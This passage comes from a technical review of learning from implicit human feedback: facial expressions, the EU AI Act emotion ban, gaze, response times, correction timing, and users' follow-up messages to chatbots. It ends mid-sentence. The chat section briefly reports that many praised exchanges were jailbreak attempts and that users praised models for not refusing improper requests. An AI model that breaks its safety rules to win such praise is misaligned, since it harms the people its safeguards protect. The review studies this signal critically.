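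A robot that wrongly assumes it has the person's full attention can also reach the wrong conclusion. It triples the odds of a mistake after every frown and halves them after every calm face. If it repeats a good action 40 times, it can expect 17 frowns and 23 calm faces. It would then put the odds that the action is a mistake at 15 to 1, and more repetitions would raise them further.

Even a person who reacts to the robot may not be judging its work. If a robot vacuum cleaner is louder on a wooden floor and its owner frowns at the noise, the robot may learn to avoid wooden floors. The assumption behind interaction-grounded learning fails in the same way when a smart speaker's owner sighs because an answer is loud. Cui and colleagues also point out that people's reactions depend on their expectations, which change as they get to know the agent. Their network did not model this.

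### Do expressions reveal emotions?

Several earlier systems treated every smile as approval. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures in the taxi recordings, but they had no strong link to good or bad events. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They cite psychologists who regard facial expressions as tools for influencing others, so that an expression's meaning varies with the person and the situation. They also cite research on cultural differences in how people recognise expressions.

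The usual reply is that a learner can manage without knowing what a person feels, as long as some reactions are more common after good events than after bad ones. EMPATHIC's network doesn't label emotions, and it did better than guessing even though smiles alone revealed little about the reward. In the same recordings, frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones.

This reply works only where the statistical link holds, and Cui and colleagues measured it in a narrow group. Their participants were mostly computer science students, aged 18 to 28, who had money at stake and watched alone. If people use expressions to influence each other, the link may be different when others are present. Somebody who frowns at a clumsy robot when alone might smile at it in front of guests, and a network trained on solitary viewers could then classify the polite smile as approval.

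Cui and colleagues expect one network to be useful for most people, but less accurate than a network trained for each person. They warn that it may work worse for groups missing from its training data. Training a separate network for each person would bring back the calibration session, with a stake large enough to make the person care about the result.

### The EU ban at work and in education

In the European Union, the difference between predicting a reward and inferring an emotion may also matter legally. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) quotes Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions. The ban covers selling such systems, putting them into service for this purpose and using them, but exempts systems intended for medical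 or safety reasons. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and this ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

According to Recital 44 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, these systems are intrusive, and employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. The recital describes the exception as covering only systems "strictly for medical or safety reasons", such as those for therapeutic use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban, but they are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

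The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not cover all emotion recognition, and Technology's Legal Edge notes that other uses can count as high-risk, which brings its own legal duties. A home robot that learns from its owner's face would fall outside the ban, but a warehouse robot that learns from workers' faces might violate it. The warehouse could argue that its robot predicts rewards and never infers emotions, but this defence would be risky if the predictions depend on detecting pleasure or disappointment.

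### What gaze adds

Gaze shows where a person's attention is but not whether they approve of what they see, so it is a poor substitute for a reward. A person may stare at a vase because they want the robot to pick it up, or because they are afraid the robot will knock it over. Gaze also influences how long people take to choose between options, but robot-learning researchers mostly use it to find out which parts of a scene matter to the task.

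### Finding the object a person means

A demonstration can be ambiguous even when the teacher does everything right. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Thomaz and colleagues, 2019), 20 people showed a robot where to put a ladle. The instruction was either to put it to the left of a red plate or to the right of a yellow bowl. Both instructions put the ladle in the same place, the gap between the plate and the bowl. The robot could not tell from the movement which object the ladle should stay beside if somebody later moved the bowl.

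On average, the teachers looked longer at the object in their instruction. Saran and colleagues added this to inverse reinforcement learning by penalising any reward function that gave less weight to the object the teacher had looked at longer. The penalty is the ratio of the two looking times. If a teacher looks at the bowl for six seconds and the plate for two, a reward function that depends mainly on the plate gets a penalty of 3, and one that depends mainly on the bowl gets none.

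They then tested the learned rewards on 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. With five video demonstrations, using gaze reduced the policy loss (the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the correct one) by an average of 67%, with reductions of 93% for the bowl and 42% for the plate. When teachers moved the robot's arm by hand instead, the average reduction was 54%. In those demonstrations, teachers kept glancing at the gripper, which made their gaze harder to interpret.

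More recent systems let people use gaze while the robot is working. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds gaze to a vision-language-action model, a pretrained model that turns camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. The person wears eye-tracking glasses, looks at an object and says a keyword. Software finds the same object in the robot's camera image, marks it and passes its location to the model.

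Over 15 tasks on a humanoid robot, this method succeeded in 83.5% of trials, compared with 23.2% for the same model given a detailed verbal description and no gaze. Part of this gain probably comes from marking the object by any means, because two other methods that located the object from the verbal description and passed its location to the same model succeeded in 40% and 42% of trials.

The keyword makes the look a deliberate instruction, like pointing, and the person can look elsewhere once the system has registered the object. If their eyes wander just as they say the keyword, the robot will choose the wrong object. Zuo and colleagues list such drifting and exploratory glances among the system's limitations. The robot also had difficulty when people switched to a different object halfway through. It succeeded in 14 of 30 of these trials, although the two other methods succeeded in only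 4 and 5.

### Gaze as an extra input

A robot working alone can learn to predict where a person would look. Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Look, Focus, Act*, recorded an operator's gaze during demonstrations and trained a robot to predict it. The robot's policy takes the predicted point as an extra input. The robot also keeps fine detail only around that point, as the human eye does, which reduces the number of image patches from 324 to 20 and the computation in its vision network by 94%.

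Across six simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in an average of 74% of attempts with predicted gaze, 70% with full detail everywhere, and 66% with 20 equally coarse patches. With distracting objects in the scene, the averages were 51%, 45% and 36%. On two real tasks, it succeeded in 40% of attempts with predicted gaze and 44% with full detail, or 35% and 33% with distracting objects. Gaze made little difference to success on these real tasks, so its main benefit was speed.

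A bad gaze prediction can also remove detail where the robot needs it. In a simulated task of hanging a package on a small hook, a version that predicted gaze and movements together succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 68% for the robot with full detail. The hook was in the blurred part of the image, and the robot had trouble shifting its gaze there.

### Gaze as a guide during training

Gaze can also help a learner ignore misleading clues. If a dashboard light comes on whenever a driver brakes, a car that learns from the driver's actions may learn to brake in response to that light instead of a red traffic light. Tracking the driver's eyes can show that the driver was looking at the road.

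One way to use this is to add a penalty during training when the learner ignores what the person looked at:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda \sum_j g_j \log\frac{g_j}{s_j}$$

The first term measures how badly the learner predicts the person's actions. In the second term, $g_j$ is the share of the person's gaze on part $j$ of the image, $s_j$ is the share of the learner's attention there, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a player looks only at the ball, the sum is 0.69 when the learner gives the ball half its attention and 3.0 when it gives the ball 5%. The learner needs no gaze data after training.

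In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a penalty of this kind to improve a basic imitation learner's scores by an average of 95% over 20 Atari games, using 15 minutes of play per game. An earlier method that used gaze as an extra input improved scores by 10%. Some of the earlier method's gain came from its larger network, since a network with the same extra layers but no gaze input also beat the basic learner.

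Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded better players on 15 games and found that the same penalty improved scores by only 1.4%, compared with 95% on the older recordings. They had found that basic imitation did poorly on the older recordings, possibly because the people in them had not played well. Percentage gains look large when the starting score is low. For example, going from 2 points to 4 is a gain of 100%.

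Their own method, GABRIL, also discourages attention to places where the person did not look, and it includes gaze from shortly before and after each moment. It improved scores by 13%, and by 27% when the researchers displayed the player's previous action in the images as a misleading clue. In a driving simulator, it improved scores by about 8%. GABRIL relies on people not looking at misleading clues, so it would work less well with a driver who often checks the dashboard light.

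The largest test on real robots is by Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, who recorded 20 operators controlling a robot while watching its camera images on a screen. Training with their gaze raised the average success rate over 18 tasks from 48.1% to 58.6%, with 100 trials per task for each version. On six of the tasks, the researchers varied the strength of the penalty and what the robot learned to attend to:

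| Attention target during training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Operator's gaze, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 73.5% |
| Operator's gaze, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 58.0% |
| Operator's gaze, $\lambda = 10$ | 38.0% |
| Gaze predicted by existing software | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All parts of the image equally | 49.5% |

The gain disappears if the penalty is ten times too strong, presumably because the robot then learns to match the operator's gaze at the expense of their actions. Software that predicts gaze provided more than half of the gain without eye tracking, so a designer would have to decide whether the remaining six percentage points justify the equipment.

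Where operators look also depends on how they control the robot. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2025), 16 people picked up cutlery and put it in a cup or on a rest, using either their own hands or devices that imitate a robot's body or camera view. With their own hands, people mostly looked at the cutlery and where it had to go. Some devices drew their gaze towards the gripper, and robots trained on that gaze sometimes did worse than robots trained without gaze data. GazeAct's operators also controlled a robot arm remotely, but their gaze still helped, so the effect probably depends on the device and the task.

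## Hesitation and response time

Eye tracking needs special equipment, but almost any interface can record how long a person takes to answer. Someone who picks tea over coffee at once probably has a clear preference, while someone who hesitates first may like both about equally. A learner that records only the answer treats these two people alike.

### How evidence builds up to a choice

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains both what people choose and how long they take. It treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that starts at zero and drifts at an average rate $v$, which is proportional to the difference in value between the two options. The person picks the first option when the evidence reaches a barrier at $+a$ and the second when it reaches a barrier at $-a$. A more cautious person has a larger $a$.

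If the noise has variance 1 per unit of time, and the choice $c$ is $+1$ for the first option and $-1$ for the second, the mean choice and the mean decision time $T$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = \tanh(av) \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av) \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{v}{a}$$

The choice probabilities are the same as under the noisy choice rule with $\beta = 2a$, so the model adds a prediction about time to a rule that many learners already use. With $a = 1$, it predicts:

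| Drift $v$ | Better option chosen | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Between $v = 2$ and $v = 3$, the choices hardly change, but the mean response time falls by almost a third. Response times can therefore distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one when the choices look the same.

Response time shows how strong a person's preference is, but not which option they prefer. If a robot doesn't know which of two buttons means "correct", swapping the meanings leaves every response time unchanged, so the robot can't use response times to work out which button means "correct".

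### When choice frequencies mislead

*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that when a person picks one option more than half the time, we can conclude that they prefer it only by making an assumption about noise that we cannot test from choices alone.

In one example, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. Their taste for risk varies from one occasion to the next, and they take the certain payment 60% of the time. The lottery is still worth slightly more to them on average, because they sometimes prefer it much more strongly than they ever prefer the certain payment. Its advantage in utility ranges from −0.83 to 2.31, with an average of 0.05.

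Response times can help if larger differences in utility produce faster choices. Suppose the person picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $p$, and $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ are the shares of the $x$ choices and the $y$ choices that take no longer than $t$. The data reveal a preference for $x$ if

$$F_y(t) \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

The condition is that, for any time limit, the person chose $x$ at least as often as $y$ within it. Fast choices come from large differences, so if this holds, large differences must favour $x$ at least as often as $y$, and the average difference must favour $x$ too.

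In the lottery example, the certain payment fails this test because differences above 0.83 always favour the lottery, so the fastest choices are all for the lottery. The lottery also fails, because the person picks it less often overall. The test therefore prevents the wrong conclusion here but doesn't establish which option the person prefers.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal a person's preference between options they have never compared. Suppose somebody picks tea over coffee 60% of the time and tea over water 80% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the times to compare are the $(1-p)/p$ percentiles rather than the averages, where $p$ is the fraction of the time the person picks tea. These are the 67th percentile for tea over coffee and the 25th for tea over water. If these times are three seconds and one second, coffee is closer to tea in value than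 water is, so the person prefers coffee to water.

Data from a drift-diffusion model always pass the test in favour of the better option. The test still works if response times contain extra noise, provided that the noise doesn't systematically make small differences in preference look large. Habit could have this effect, because a person may quickly take the certain payment without strongly preferring it.

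### Learning a reward from choices and times

When data are limited, response times can also make learning faster. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the ratio $v/a$ for each pair of options by dividing the sum of the coded choices by the total decision time. It then uses linear regression to relate these estimates to the options' features.

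Suppose two people each pick tea over coffee ten times out of ten. One takes 3.3 units of time in total and the other takes 4.8, so their ratios of choices to time are 3.0 and 2.1. The usual method, logistic regression on choices alone, can't distinguish them, and its estimate is infinite when a person always picks the same option from a single pair.

Under the variance formulas of Li and colleagues, response times add almost no information when the two options are close in value, and much more when they are far apart. With $a = 1$ and repeated questions about one pair, a timed choice gives about as much information as 1.2 untimed ones when $v = 0.5$, 7 when $v = 2$ and 34 when $v = 3$.

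One study tested the use of response times on a bandit problem, in which a system has a fixed amount of time to ask a person questions and must then recommend the best option. It used three existing datasets of people choosing between foods, with 42, 31 and 39 participants. Using response times along with choices consistently reduced the rate of wrong recommendations. Focusing on pairs that the person values almost equally, where choices alone are most informative, worked worse than expected because people answer such questions slowly and the system has to guess which pairs are close.

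The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant's data, then used the model instead of the participant to generate answers to the system's questions and the response times. The results show that the method works for people who behave as the model assumes.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the idea to data that a system has already collected and to rewards that a neural network represents. Such data may contain only one answer per pair, so the learner has to predict the mean time $t(X)$ for each pair $X$ with another model. Any mistake in that prediction would distort the reward. They reduce the damage with this loss, where $Y$ is the coded choice, $T$ is the observed time, $r$ is the reward difference to be learned, and $\tilde r$ is a rough first estimate of it from choices alone:

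$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(Y - (T - t(X))\,\tilde r(X) - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2\right]$$

For example, a pair with a true reward difference of 3 has a mean choice of 0.995 and a mean time of 0.33. If the learner predicts a mean time of 0.40, dividing the mean choice by the predicted time gives 2.49. The middle term of the loss uses the learner's rough estimate of the reward difference, 2.5, to correct for the gap between observed and predicted times, which raises the answer to 2.91. The loss is Neyman orthogonal, meaning that small errors in the two preliminary estimates have little effect on the answer.

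For linear rewards, the variance of the choice-only estimate provably grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the new estimate's variance grows far more slowly. In a simulation with neural-network rewards and a high barrier ($a = 2.5$), the mean squared error was 20.2 with choices alone, 13.2 with response times but no correction, and 10.1 with the correction. The reward lost by picking worse options fell much less, from 0.376 with choices alone to 0.317 with uncorrected response times and 0.309 with the correction. Response times mainly improved the estimates of how much better an option was, which matters less if the system only has to pick the better one.

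Another test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images and their prompts. The corrected loss again did best, but the choices and response times came from an existing reward model and a simulated drift-diffusion process. The test therefore doesn't show whether real annotators' response times would help train a reward model.

### Where the person is looking

The basic model assumes that evidence builds up at the same average rate throughout a decision. In the attentional version, looking at an option speeds up the evidence for it. A simple form discounts the option the person is not looking at:

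$$v = \text{value of the option in view} - \theta \times \text{value of the other option}$$

Here $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose tea is worth 3, coffee is worth 2 and $\theta$ is 0.5. Evidence moves towards tea at a rate of 2 while the person looks at the tea, and towards coffee at a rate of 0.5 while they look at the coffee. If they divide their time equally, the average drift is 0.75 towards tea. If they look at the coffee 80% of the time, the average drift is zero, so they may take a long time to decide and often pick the coffee.

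A slow choice can therefore reflect where someone looked as well as how much they like the options. Earlier researchers had recorded eye movements for two of the three food datasets and fitted the attentional version to them. Li and colleagues used the simpler version, but suggest that eye tracking could help filter out answers from people who weren't paying attention.

### Other reasons for a slow answer

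Reading a question and pressing a button take time even when the decision is easy. The model represents this as a fixed non-decision time. In the food dataset with 42 people, the fitted values ranged from 0.21 to 1.92 seconds. If a learner doesn't subtract a constant delay of 0.5 units, its ratio falls from 3 to 1.2 for a strong preference and from 0.5 to 0.32 for a weak one. The strong preference still has the higher ratio, which helps explain why ignoring the delay hardly affected the recommendations in the bandit simulations.

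The estimated size of the reward is more sensitive to errors in the non-decision time. Sawarni and colleagues state that such an error has only a second-order effect on their estimate, but their loss function doesn't support this. If the error makes every recorded time too long by $\epsilon$, the predicted mean time is also too long by $\epsilon$. The correction term then averages to zero, and the estimate becomes $\mathbb{E}[Y]/(\mathbb{E}[T]+\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a true reward difference of 3 is estimated as 2.3.

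Reading time is a bigger problem when it varies, and Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks it may depend on the text. An annotator with a strong preference between two long chatbot answers could take longer to choose than one with a mild preference between two short ones. A learner would have to account for the length and difficulty of each text before treating the remaining time as hesitation.

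Caution also slows people down, but it makes their choices more consistent, whereas a weak preference makes them less consistent. With $v = 1$, raising the barrier from 1 to 2 increases the mean time from 0.76 to 1.93 and the share of better choices from 88% to 98%. In principle, a learner can separate caution from preference strength, because choices alone give $av$, the ratio gives $v/a$, and the square root of their product is the size of $v$. But if the person always picks the same option, the data don't determine $av$. In the bandit simulations, an estimator of this kind performed less consistently than the simple ratio. The ratio is enough to rank one person's options if their caution stays the same, but not to compare the strength of two people's preferences.

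Distraction is harder to correct. Suppose a person with $v = 3$ is interrupted for five units of time during one answer in ten. Their mean response time rises from 0.33 to 0.83, and the ratio falls to 1.2. A person with a true drift of 1.2 would pick the worse option about 8% of the time, so with enough answers, a learner could notice that the distracted person picks it less often than their speed suggests. The learner could still mistake them for a cautious person unless it also checked for a few very long response times. For one food dataset, Li and colleagues discarded answers faster than 200 milliseconds or more than five standard deviations slower than average, but this leaves short distractions in the data.

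If somebody finds one button hard to reach, they will be slow whenever they choose that option. A designer can check for this by swapping which option each button selects. If the delay stays with the button, it comes from the movement. Network lag also matters if a server records the times, since a steady lag acts like extra reading time and an irregular one acts like distraction. Recording the times on the person's own device avoids both problems.

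### When a supervisor steps in

A person supervising a robot also decides whether and when to take over. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studies what this timing reveals. Each of 120 people watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put blocks into matching holes, and could push the arm at any time to correct it. Sometimes the arm headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. Participants made 3,585 corrections in total.

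The researchers trained a model to predict when people would step in, using seven features of the robot's movement, such as its direction and how directly it approached the goal. It predicted corrections better than a model that used only how efficient the path was. They then turned the prediction around with Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid t_c, \xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g, \xi)$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal, $\xi$ is the robot's planned path and $t_c$ is the moment the person intervened. If the person grabs the arm just as it turns away from the green hole, green becomes more likely to be the goal, because someone who wanted a hole further along the path would probably have waited.

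For corrections in the first 90% of the path, combining this timing with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed it gave better estimates of the goal than either source alone. When the researchers included the latest corrections, adding timing made the estimates worse. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal. Timing is therefore most useful for helping a robot respond before a correction is finished. The researchers tested this only on recordings, so the robot did not use the estimates during the corrections.

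A late correction can also mislead a robot. If a supervisor lets a self-driving car drift for several seconds before taking over, the car may learn that drifting is acceptable. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had human experts supervise simulated cars. Some experts failed to react in time, while others saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover.

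The experts graded the delay of each intervention from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash or an intervention too late to prevent one. The learner treats a stretch of driving that led to an intervention as worse than one that didn't, but only if the expert was at least as tolerant during the stretch that led to it. The lack of an intervention therefore counts for more when the expert was attentive than when the expert was distracted.

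On a simulated highway, the new method crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for a standard method that only imitates the expert's corrections. When the researchers replaced the experts' grades with the level of tolerance they had asked for, the new method's failure rate rose to 58%. At a simulated road junction, the improvement was small, from 45% to 40%. An earlier method that treated driving long before an intervention as good failed in every highway run.

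It isn't clear how trust affects the delay. Zhu and colleagues expect people to wait longer as a robot improves, because they trust it to recover. But in their earlier analysis of the block experiment, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to step in sooner when the robot seemed more competent, sometimes unnecessarily. So a robot can't assume that a late correction means the person was satisfied until then, or that an early one means the mistake was serious.

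### Pauses in shared movements

A pause can also be a signal to another person. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), which presents a dataset of hesitant movements that dancers taught to robots, notes that people use hesitation to negotiate who goes first, show uncertainty or soften a commitment. When two people reach for the same object, their hesitation has a characteristic pattern of acceleration. Researchers have copied this pattern in robots and tested whether people can distinguish it from an abrupt stop.

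That research is about people interpreting a robot's hesitation, whereas here a robot has to interpret a person's. A person who holds out a cup and stops halfway may be unsure whether to let go, or may be waiting for the robot to take it. Someone who guides a robot arm towards a shelf and then reverses may have changed their mind about the shelf or found the joint too stiff to move. Acceleration may help distinguish hesitation from a sudden stop, but it doesn't show what the person is hesitating about. In the cup example, the robot could open its gripper and wait. If the person then moves the cup closer, they were probably waiting for the robot.

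## Reactions of users in conversations with language models

When a chatbot gives a poor answer, the person often types something next, and the software can record it. The words themselves are rarely a mystery, because language models have learned how people normally use them. It is much less clear what they imply about the previous answer. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" may have spotted a mistake, or may want to be certain before acting on advice they like. Most reactions in a chat or coding session have at least two readings:

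| Reaction | Reading as approval | Reading as disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | The user liked the answer and wants a variation | The answer missed the point |
| Correcting the answer | It was close enough to be worth fixing | It was wrong |
| Saying thanks | It helped | The user is politely ending a useless chat |
| Asking a follow-up question | It made the user curious | It left something out |
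| Editing the text or code | It was a good start | It needed repair |
| Accepting a suggestion | It was what the user wanted | It was wrong, but quicker to fix than to write afresh |
| Ignoring a suggestion | It was right, but the user had already begun typing the same thing | It was wrong |
| Leaving | The user had what they needed | The user gave up |

A person who corrects a chatbot usually wants a better answer now and isn't trying to change how it answers other people. Developers who train on the correction use it for a purpose the person may not have intended.

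### From the next message to training data

To learn from chat logs, developers usually have a language model check each message after the user's first for feedback on the previous answer and classify that feedback, for example as praise, a correction or a rephrased request. Developers can then train directly on the praised answers, turn each reaction into a reward, or have a model rewrite a criticised answer to address the complaint. The original and rewritten answers form a preference pair, like the two answers that an annotator compares in RLHF.

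Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for user feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of them first went through 300 conversations by hand, removed the offensive and non-English ones, and found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Users most often repeated or rephrased their request (37 cases) or asked for clarification (24), and they gave praise in only nine cases.

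Their automatic detector found 58 of the 101 cases and wrongly flagged 76 other messages, though it never confused praise with criticism. Some of the false alarms were debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked, got a general answer, and then asked whether they could make it on their own computer. The detector classified this as a request for something missing from the first answer, but the researchers considered it a new question.

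The detector extracted about 174,000 examples from the whole collection, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. The researchers trained three models on praised answers alone, and a human judge preferred them to the original versions in 69% to 82% of comparisons. The originals had only been through general pretraining, so part of this gain may come from training on chat answers of any kind.

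*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used WildChat, a collection of chats by people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs. GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one turn. On a test set of 50 conversations, 83% of the messages it marked as dissatisfied were, but it missed more than half of the dissatisfied messages. The human annotators also had trouble agreeing about dissatisfaction, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

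For each complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, and a model wrote a new answer with the summary as an instruction. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers, this produced 20,281 preference pairs. Training on them raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers. But comparable data that GPT-4 wrote and judged without users raised it to 32.5%. For another model, Qwen 2, the data without users did slightly better, 40.6% against 39.4%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from GPT-4's answers, not from the users' reactions.

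Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on how researchers define it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as new attempts with feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. If a user asks for a poem and then for a shorter one, the second message is a complaint under a broad definition but the next step of the task under a narrow one.

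### Rereading past exchanges

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), a model judged its own past actions from what people wrote next. This can work even if the model is bad at the task, because understanding the reaction is often easier than doing the task. For example, someone who hears "no, not that one" knows that they chose wrongly, even if they never understood the request.

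In a game used to test the idea, a person and a model both see ten abstract shapes, but only the person knows which three to five are the targets. The person describes the targets in writing, and the model selects or deselects shapes. Descriptions are ambiguous, since the same shape can look like a bat or a lowercase "w". The pair has 20 turns to select exactly the right set.

The researchers first trained the model on 25 games between people. After each round of games with people, they gave the original version of the model, from before this training, a record of each action and the messages that followed, and it labelled the action positive or negative. They gave it a list of typical cues, such as "no" and "undo" for disapproval and "good" or moving on for approval, and told it to lean towards "negative" when a message sounded neutral. They then retrained the playing model on the positive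 actions and started another round.

Paid workers played 7,230 games over four weeks with six versions of the method. The best version's success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds, and its average game shrank from 8.9 turns to 6.7. In the last round, the researchers also retested the original model, which succeeded in only 33% of games, so the improvement was not just due to workers getting better at describing shapes. The evidence is strong because the study measured whether people achieved their goal and included a control. Pairs of people succeeded in every game.

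Versions that also learned from negative labels did worse. With ten shapes to select or deselect, there are 1,023 possible actions each turn, and a negative label rules out only one of them. A positive label identifies an action worth repeating, and these labels were reliable. Human annotators judged that more than 90% of the actions labelled positive had received a positive or neutral reaction.

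The game also made reactions easier to interpret than they are in ordinary chats. The person had only one goal, so if they described another shape next, the last selection was probably right. In an ordinary chat, a change of subject can also mean that the user has given up. The method cannot learn from the last action of a game, because no message follows it.

### When feedback made models worse

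Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints help with the wide range of requests that people bring to chatbots. They collected answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from the original request alone or from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on new answers from 20,000 conversations at a time.

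They measured the results on two benchmarks that GPT-4 scores. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short two-part questions written for testing chatbots, while WildBench has longer and more complicated requests from real users. Higher scores are better:

| Source of complaints and model trained | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
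| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint improved results on MT-Bench in three of the four cases and worsened them on WildBench in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely.

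*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A model that learns to answer the first request with a vegan recipe has learned a requirement that most people asking for pasta don't have. When the researchers used a language model to sort real complaints, it classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Liu and colleagues did not remove complaints that fail this test, which may have contributed to the losses on WildBench.

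Training only on whether each reaction was good or bad also gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained the models towards answers that users praised and away from answers they criticised. Mistral improved, but Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with reactions from LMSYS and to 24.3 with reactions from WildChat.

Praise was an especially doubtful signal. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than random ones, and Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, where people often come to test models, many of the praised exchanges were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules). In WildChat, where people mostly bring everyday tasks, the prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than the rest. Praise can therefore indicate a lot about who is using a model and still be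 a poor reason to train the model to repeat the answer.

The comparison also made it hard for user feedback to show a benefit. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than the models that had written the original answers, so it could often correct their faults without reading the user's complaint.

### Whether automatic judges miss the improvement

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints do lead to better answers, but that the language models used as judges often fail to detect the improvement. They planted errors in 2,000 answers. In one example, the error removes the condition from a database command, so that it deletes every user instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer, with either an explanation of the error or no feedback. They repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints.

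They also had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between the two revisions or call a tie. The last column covers only the cases in which the revision with feedback solved the problem and the other did not:

| Revising model and data | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Judge chose the revision that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
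| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The smaller model gained more from feedback, since it could find fewer errors by itself. The judge did worst on the errors that Gemini 3 Flash had missed, probably because the judge also had trouble detecting them.

The results for planted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The results for real complaints are weaker. A language model judged whether a revision had solved the problem by checking whether it addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written with knowledge of the complaint. The model's judgements also agreed poorly with a human annotator's (kappa = 0.24).

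Such errors by judges could explain why, in Liu and colleagues' study, a scoring model that was not given the complaint preferred the answer written with the complaint to the one written without it only 19% of the time. These errors explain the drop on WildBench less well, because there the trained models were answering new questions that nobody had complained about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect that feedback that helps models revise answers will also help train them, but they did not test this.

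### Newer ways to train on conversations

To handle personal wishes, Jin and colleagues at Meta summarise each user's preferences from their past chats. The model receives this summary in training and in use, so it can link a user's wish for vegan food to that user instead of to pasta. When a user complains, the model rewrites its answer, and the researchers discard the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original. When the user sends no follow-up message, the model generates 64 answers, and a reward model that uses the summary picks the best and the worst as a preference pair.

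The version of Jin and colleagues' method for requests without follow-ups reached a 77.9% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Learning from complaints raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the complaints came from simulated users who pointed out errors that human annotators had already marked. Jin and colleagues found that filtering out poor data was essential.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a detector nor a rewritten answer. They compare how likely the model was to write each token (a word or part of a word) before and after it reads the user's next message:

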